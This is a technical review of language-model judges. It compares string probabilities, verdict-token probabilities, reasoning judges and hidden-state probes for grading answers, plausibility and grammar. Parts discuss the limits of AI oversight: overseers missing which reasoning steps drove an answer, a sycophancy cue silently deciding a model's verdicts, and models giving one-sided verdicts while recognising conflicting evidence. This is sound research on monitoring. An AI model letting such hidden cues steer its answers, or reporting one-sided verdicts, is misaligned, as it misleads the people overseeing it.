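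The two readings can disagree often and still have similar accuracy. On the exam questions, the newer Mistral 7B model had a mismatch of 10.2%, but the readings differed in accuracy by only 0.4 points. In most of the disagreements, either both answers must have been wrong or each reading must have been right about equally often.

In newer models, the most probable answer and the generated answer can agree almost perfectly when answers are short. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares the two in OLMo 2, both in the base model and after supervised tuning. They matched in 98.8% to 99.9% of cases across four sets of questions, with and without the chat format. These results don't cover judges that write an explanation before the verdict.

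The beginning of the reply is an even worse place to read the verdict's probability when the judge is a reasoning model. *SLMJury* (2026) compares verdicts limited to 10 tokens with verdicts given after up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. Models that always reason used up the 10 tokens before giving a verdict, so a researcher has to read their verdict probability after the reasoning ends.

### Reasoning before the verdict

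Reading the probability at the verdict solves the problem of position, but by then the reasoning has usually determined the answer. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's study, reasoning reduced the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale (about 0.8 to 0.3 points on the nine-point scale). When GPT-4o chose directly between two responses, the standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002, which corresponds to a probability of about four in a million for the losing response.

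The next table shows accuracy on RewardBench when the judges scored one response at a time.

| Judge | Written score, without → with reasoning | Mean score, without → with reasoning | Lead of the mean, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% → 85.1% | 88.0% → 87.4% | 4.0 → 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% → 69.6% | 79.3% → 72.7% | 7.1 → 3.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7% → 60.4% | 72.1% → 63.8% | 9.4 → 3.4 |
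| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0% → 64.3% | 75.2% → 64.6% | 9.2 → 0.3 |

On average, the mean's lead over the written scores shrank from 7.4 points to 2.3, because the mean scores lost 6.5 points of accuracy and the written scores lost only 1.4.

Reasoning can also narrow the gap while making a judge better. When Llama chose directly between two responses, reasoning raised the accuracy of its written verdicts on RewardBench from 58.9% to 68.9% and that of its probability-based verdicts from 68.6% to 74.2%. The gap again shrank by roughly half, from 9.7 points to 5.3. An operator therefore can't tell from a smaller gap whether reasoning helped, and has to compare both kinds of verdict with known answers.

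Wang, Zhang and Choi used only one reasoning prompt per format and didn't optimise it, so better prompts might have improved the written verdicts. They also read the distribution after a single piece of reasoning. With $S$ for the score and $R$ for the reasoning text, the full variance of the judge's score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(S\mid R)\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[S\mid R]\big)$$

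The uncertainty in a judge's verdict has two parts, the uncertainty that remains once the reasoning is written and the variation between different pieces of reasoning. The token probabilities after one piece of reasoning measure only the first part. A judge might reason its way to "Yes" in 70% of runs and to "No" in 30%, and give its verdict a probability of 0.999 each time. That probability suggests near certainty, although a new run would often produce the opposite verdict.

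*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested the open model gpt-oss-120b on fact-checking. The model read a claim with evidence, wrote a short explanation and then chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or insufficient evidence. In 279 replies, the probability of the chosen verdict had a median of 1.000 and never fell below 0.99998. In 57 of these replies, the model chose "supported" or "refuted" although the dataset listed the evidence as conflicting, and "conflicting" was never among the 20 most likely tokens.

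The researchers had also run the same model on another company's servers, using greedy decoding and the same prompts and claims. The two runs gave different verdicts on 62 of the 279 claims, or 22%. The servers may have run the model in slightly different ways, so this doesn't measure how often verdicts would change between runs on one server. But a probability above 0.9999 showed only that the verdict followed from the explanation the model had just written, and clearly not that the verdict was stable.

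Some training methods reward a model's reasoning according to how probable it makes a known correct answer. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) reports that this probability distinguishes less well between good and bad reasoning as the reasoning gets longer. The paper studies rewards, not judges, but it suggests that long reasoning can weaken the graded information in answer probabilities more generally.

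### Judges trained to reason

Those judges reasoned because they were prompted to, whereas *J1* (2025) describes models that learn to reason as judges through reinforcement learning. A J1 judge reads a question and two responses, reasons, and names the better response. It earns a reward of 1 for the right choice and 0 otherwise, with a further reward for choosing the same response when the order of the two is swapped.

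The reward for a correct choice gives the judge no reason to keep graded probabilities. Suppose response A is better with probability $c$, given everything the judge can know, and the judge names A with probability $q$. Its expected reward is

$$qc + (1-q)(1-c) = (1-c) + q(2c-1)$$

Whenever $c$ is above one half, this rises with $q$, so the best policy is to name A every time, whether $c$ is 0.51 or 0.99. Under the loss used in pretraining and supervised tuning, by contrast, the best value of $q$ is $c$ itself. A penalty for moving away from the reference model would weaken the push toward always naming A, as the formula for preference training showed.

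It is still unclear whether J1's verdict probabilities become this extreme. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested J1 models alongside ordinary models prompted to judge, but they compared stated confidence, agreement among ten sampled verdicts, and a probe on the model's activations. They left out verdict-token probabilities, and consider that calibration methods based on a single output token don't apply to judges that reason in text.

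In their results, J1 training had no consistent effect on stated confidence. On questions with objectively correct answers, the calibration error of that confidence fell from 0.131 to 0.074 for Llama 70B, rose from 0.174 to 0.213 for Llama 8B, and hardly changed for Qwen 32B.

On the same questions, the probe's errors were between 0.018 and 0.069 in the J1 models, so their activations still contained usable information about uncertainty after the reasoning. Some of that information may have come from the text, because the prompt asked every judge to express its uncertainty before the verdict. On RewardBench, which wasn't in its training data, the probe was worse calibrated than stated confidence in all six J1 and prompted models from the Llama and Qwen families. It was too cautious on these easier items. Gulati and Wunder's probe similarly lost accuracy on a new dataset.

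A different training objective could preserve graded verdicts. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that a judge used to train other models should give calibrated rewards. Such rewards could reflect the judge's uncertainty, and an operator could compare them across prompts.

### Access to token probabilities

Reading a verdict's probability requires less access to the model than measuring a string's probability, because it requires only the probabilities of the most likely tokens at one position in the model's own reply. This allowed Wang, Zhang and Choi to study the score distributions of GPT-4o, a closed model.

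Commercial services that return token probabilities typically limit them to the 20 most likely tokens at each position. When Gulati and Wunder recalculated $p(\text{YES})$ under this limit, its AUROC changed by less than 0.0001. "YES" and "NO" were almost always among the top 20. The limit matters more for judges that reason before giving a verdict, as the missing "conflicting" verdicts of gpt-oss-120b show.

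Open weights don't guarantee access to token probabilities either, unless the operator runs the model. Groq served gpt-oss-120b for the main experiment in *Cherry-pick Override* but didn't return token probabilities for it, so the researchers had to use another provider for that measurement. An operator who relies on verdict probabilities has to check both the model and the service, and may lose them by changing either.

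When token probabilities aren't available, repeated sampling can approximate a judge's distribution over ratings. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that when judges rated the same response ten times at a temperature of 0.7, at least one rating in five typically differed from the most frequent one. Averaging the ratings can break ties between written scores. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, as GPT-4o's did without reasoning, the average of ten has a standard error of about 0.25 points. Sampling ten ratings takes ten times as much computation, but for a judge that reasons, it also captures how ratings vary with the reasoning, which token probabilities after a single piece of reasoning don't show.

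A second question can reveal information that a written verdict leaves out. In *Cherry-pick Override*, GPT-5.6 Terra gave a one-sided verdict on 44 claims whose evidence the dataset labeled as conflicting. When asked separately whether the evidence contained both support and refutation, it answered yes for 29 and quoted a passage for each side. Claude Sonnet 5 did the same for 28 of its 45 such claims. On claims where a one-sided verdict was correct, the two models answered yes only 8% and 12% of the time. The labels are uncertain, since two human reviewers agreed on only 10 of 20 claims in a trial. Still, the models could often identify conflicting evidence that their verdicts omitted, and an operator could discover this from their written answers alone.

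## Harder judgments, and what string probability leaves out

String probability loses much of its advantage when a judgment depends on more than grammar. In fine-grained plausibility judgments, even a prompted model with 4 billion parameters did better than the best probability-based score, although the comparison gave the prompted models an advantage. Researchers can also read information about grammar from a model's internal activations that its string probabilities don't reflect. Prompted answers may miss some of this information too, even where they do better than string probability.

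### Grammar, plausibility and truth

String probability works for grammar because the message cancels out within a minimal pair. A true claim and a false one carry different messages. If both are equally well worded, then approximately

$$\log P(s_{\text{true}}) - \log P(s_{\text{false}}) \approx \log P(m_{\text{true}}) - \log P(m_{\text{false}})$$

String probability still depends on how likely people are to write each claim. Suppose 60% of the texts that name Australia's capital say Sydney. A model that predicted those texts perfectly would give "Sydney" a probability of 0.6, so comparing string probabilities would give the wrong city. A larger model's estimate would only get closer to 0.6. Most facts aren't like this, and a context that suggests a careful author would help, but the problem remains wherever an error is common or the truth is rarely written down.

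An overseer that receives a single answer, argument or program also has no corrected version to compare it with.

Length makes this worse. Suppose a wrong sign in a 400-token maths solution lowers its log probability by 5, while two correct solutions differ by 50 because of their wording. String probability would then mostly rank solutions by how conventional their wording is. String probability can still be useful for code. In the FLORA experiments described earlier, Gemma 4 31B's generator score ranked correct programs above incorrect ones 73% of the time before training.

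String probability reflects plausibility less closely than it reflects grammar, but more closely than truth. People write about plausible events more often than implausible ones, so the base models that Kauf and colleagues tested gave the plausible sentence the higher probability in 71–97% of pairs.

### Four grades of plausibility

In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) tested finer distinctions. They had language models write sets of four sentences that differ only in who performs an action. In one set, a goalie, a referee, a hockey player and a ballerina each catch a soccer ball by hand on a soccer field. The goalie is meant to be clearly plausible, the referee somewhat plausible, the hockey player somewhat implausible and the ballerina clearly implausible. Eight psycholinguistics students rated 30 such sets, or 120 sentences.

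The researchers ranked the people in each set by three scores, all computed from Qwen3-30B's token probabilities:

- The sentence score is the log probability of the whole sentence.
- The scene score is the log probability of everything after the person, given the person.
- The person score is the log probability of the person after a description of the scene that ends "This person is a".

The table shows how many of the 30 sentences in each grade each method placed correctly.

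| Method | Clearly plausible | Somewhat plausible | Somewhat implausible | Clearly implausible | All 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence score | 15 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 49 (41%) |
| Scene score | 12 | 9 | 14 | 13 | 48 (40%) |
| Person score | 18 | 9 | 12 | 19 | 58 (48%) |
| Weakest judge (Qwen3-4B) | 27 | 7 | 7 | 28 | 69 (58%) |
| Strongest judge (GPT-5.1 with reasoning) | 28 | 9 | 17 | 28 | 82 (68%) |

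A random ranking would place 25% correctly. The best probability-based score was ten points below the weakest judge and twenty below the strongest.

Baghel and colleagues consider this limit structural. A judge has to check several conditions together to recognise something as unusual but plausible, or as related but out of place. They think token probabilities alone can't provide such a judgment, however much context one adds.

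### Whether the limit is structural

All three scores come from one model, so the judges' lead may partly reflect better models. That can't explain all of it, because Qwen3-30B also did better when prompted than by its own probabilities. It placed 77 sentences correctly when prompted without reasoning and 80 with reasoning, compared with 58 by its best probability-based score. Without reasoning, the accuracy gap is −16 points.

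However, the results by grade don't fit the structural explanation well. That explanation concerns the two middle grades, but most of the judges' lead over the person score comes from the two extreme grades, where they were right on 55 or 56 of 60 sentences and the person score on 37. Those sentences shouldn't require much reasoning about conditions, since they turn on facts such as that goalies catch soccer balls and ballerinas don't. In the middle grades, the person score was right on 21 of 60 sentences and Qwen3-4B on only 14. GPT-5.1 was right on 26, but it did no better than the person score on the "somewhat plausible" sentences.

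The scores themselves may be partly to blame. If the model's probabilities were fully consistent, Bayes' rule would relate two of them:

$$\log P(\text{person}\mid\text{scene}) = \log P(\text{scene}\mid\text{person}) + \log P(\text{person}) - \log P(\text{scene})$$

The person score therefore still favours common job titles, although Baghel and colleagues say it avoids any penalty for rare ones. It also penalises titles with more tokens. The scene score removes the effect of the title's frequency but did worse, so frequency bias doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

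The judges also had more information. Their prompt defined the four grades, gave each person's intended grade and asked whether it was right, while the probability-based scores had to recover the order without this information. The scores also seem to have been compared with the intended grades, but the judges with the students' majority ratings. These results show that prompting can work much better than some simple probability-based scores on the same model, but they don't establish a limit on token probabilities in general. Establishing one would require testing several base models, using the same reference grades for both methods, and leaving the intended grades out of the prompt.

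Larger judges did better only up to a point. Without reasoning, the Qwen3 models with 4, 30 and 80 billion parameters placed 69, 77 and 77 sentences correctly. Reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score from 72 to 82 but added at most 3 to any other judge's. Human disagreement limits how high these scores can go. GPT-5.1 agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other (kappa of 0.530 and 0.529).

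Combining judges didn't help either. On the "somewhat implausible" sentences, a majority vote of six judge configurations was right 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the best one alone. All 11 configurations in the study failed on the same five sentences.

### Producing answers and checking them

The string probability of an answer measures how likely a model is to write it. If a model can check answers that it would rarely produce, string probability should underestimate how well it can judge them.

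*UQ* tested whether models improve faster at judging answers than at producing them. The researchers took 500 questions that weren't multiple-choice from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. They had models of increasing capability, including OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, answer the questions. The models then judged each other's answers without seeing the correct ones. From o3-mini to o4-mini to o3, accuracy at judging rose faster than accuracy at answering.

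This difference is between two kinds of written output, a model's answers and its verdicts, so it isn't the accuracy gap. But it suggests why the accuracy gap might become more negative on hard questions as models improve. If string probability improves only as fast as a model's ability to produce answers, prompted judgments could become the more accurate of the two. Testing this would require string probabilities for the same answers.

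The comparison may exaggerate the improvement in judging. Even the strongest model answered most questions wrongly, so a judge could get a high score by rejecting nearly everything. Stronger models also judged weaker ones, whose answers were wrong more often. Suppose three models answer 10%, 15% and 20% of questions correctly, and each judges the other two. If they all rejected every answer, the weakest would score 82.5% and the strongest 87.5%, even if neither could tell right answers from wrong ones. The three OpenAI models also differ in more than size, so the result can't isolate the effect of scale.

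Researchers used prompted judges to screen answers to 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The best model's answers passed this screening for only 15% of the questions. Because nobody knew the correct answers, they used the judges mainly to rule out bad answers before people checked the rest.

### Which reasoning steps matter

An overseer may also have to judge how a model reached its answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether judges can tell which steps in a written solution changed the outcome. They define the importance of a step $a$ after the text $s$ as

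$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the probability that the model will reach its final answer when it continues from $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the same probability after it has written step $a$. The researchers estimated these probabilities by sampling 50 continuations from each point.

Two steps can read alike but differ greatly in importance. In one geometry solution, a step that raised a possible error in the problem setup changed nothing. A later step raised a possible error in the coordinates of one point, and the probability of the model's final answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

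Du and colleagues asked four Qwen judges to rate the steps in maths solutions by Qwen3-1.7B. They counted a step as important if it changed the probability by more than 0.1, and only 1.8% of steps did. They measured success by PR-AUC, which is roughly the share of flagged steps that are important, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Random ratings would score about 0.02.

The score rose from 0.021 for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters to 0.065 for one with 27 billion. Because the importance labels come from a limited number of samples, even a perfect judge couldn't score 1. The researchers estimated the achievable maximum at about 0.6, so the best judge got only about 8% of the way from chance to that ceiling. The judges differ in generation as well as size, and the 27-billion model did better than an older one with 32 billion parameters.

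These scores show that a judge may learn little from the text about what drove an answer. The smallest judge was the model that had written the solutions, now with thinking mode on, and it did no better than chance. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that models have no special access to their own string probabilities. The scores don't measure how well the judges would detect incorrect steps, because whether a step is correct doesn't determine whether it affects the outcome.

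Training the judges helped mainly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer, where scores reached 0.28 to 0.30, while scores for solutions that ended in a right answer stayed between 0.065 and 0.10. The trained 1.7-billion-parameter model did about as well as the trained 27-billion-parameter one, so larger judges may not solve this problem. The improvement on wrong answers may also come partly from an easy cue, because the important step was often the one that stated the final answer.

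In another experiment, Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 accounts of personal conflicts and asked whether each author was in the wrong. Adding the claim that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong raised the model's agreement with that view from 37% to 95%. The share of responses with at least one important step fell from 58% to 15%, though the model still wrote about 16 steps on average. An overseer could examine every argument in such a response without finding that the claim about the expert had largely determined the answer.

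### Grammar in the hidden states

Two studies from 2026 found that models represent grammaticality separately from string probability. Both trained probes on the models' internal activations, or hidden states.

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences from existing texts and made ungrammatical versions by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token to distinguish the original sentences from the ungrammatical versions. They tested the probe on established grammar benchmarks, using six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

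The probe was more accurate than string probability on the English grammar tests, but less accurate at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones. The two scores were weakly to moderately correlated (0.09 to 0.47). Adding string probability to the probe's input did not consistently improve the probe.

Part of the probe's lead comes from testing sentences individually, which is where string probability is weakest. On individual Dutch sentences, the English-trained probe for Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for string probability. But string probability was slightly more accurate at comparing the two sentences in each Dutch pair (86% against 84%). Individual testing doesn't explain every result, since the probe was also more accurate on the English and Chinese pairs.

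Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used a simpler probe on 25 pretrained models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states of grammatical sentences and those of ungrammatical ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{grammatical}} - \mu_{\text{ungrammatical}}$$

The probe calls a sentence grammatical if its hidden state $x$, after centring, points in the direction of $\theta$, which means $\theta^{T}x > 0$.

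To check that the probe wasn't just detecting probable sentences, Li and Kim trained it on unlikely grammatical sentences and likely ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability would have learned the wrong rule and failed on new sentences, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. The probe also worked almost as well on implausible sentences as on plausible ones, with an average difference of about 1 point.

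On minimal pairs, the probe was up to 13.4 points less accurate than string probability in small models and up to 6.9 points more accurate in larger ones. Prompted answers showed a similar trend on grammar, overtaking string probability near 70 billion parameters. As models grow, string probability seems to capture a smaller share of what they can use to judge grammar.

One possible explanation is that a model can detect an error after processing it, even if it hadn't assigned the error a low probability beforehand. A sentence's string probability comes from predictions the model makes before it processes each token. Both studies examined the hidden state at the final punctuation mark, which the model computes too late to affect the sentence's probability but can use to answer a question that follows. Neither study tested whether this is why prompted answers improve.

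### What a prompted judge may leave out

Prompted judgments can outperform string probability and still leave out much of what the model represents. String probability misses some of the grammatical information in the hidden states, so prompted judgments could outperform it by capturing only a little more of that information. Gulati and Wunder's probes often found errors in maths solutions that verdict probabilities missed, which suggests that this can happen on harder tasks too.

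That evidence has two weaknesses. Probes can succeed by relying on information that the model doesn't use, and the two grammar studies didn't test instruction-tuned models, the kind developers use as overseers.

A direct test would compare string probability, prompted judgment and a probe on the same tuned model and items. The most useful figure would be the share of items the prompted judge gets wrong that the probe gets right, measured on kinds of problems the probe wasn't trained on. A high share would mean that operators could improve their judges by probing the model they already have. If the share were close to zero, they would probably need a better model.
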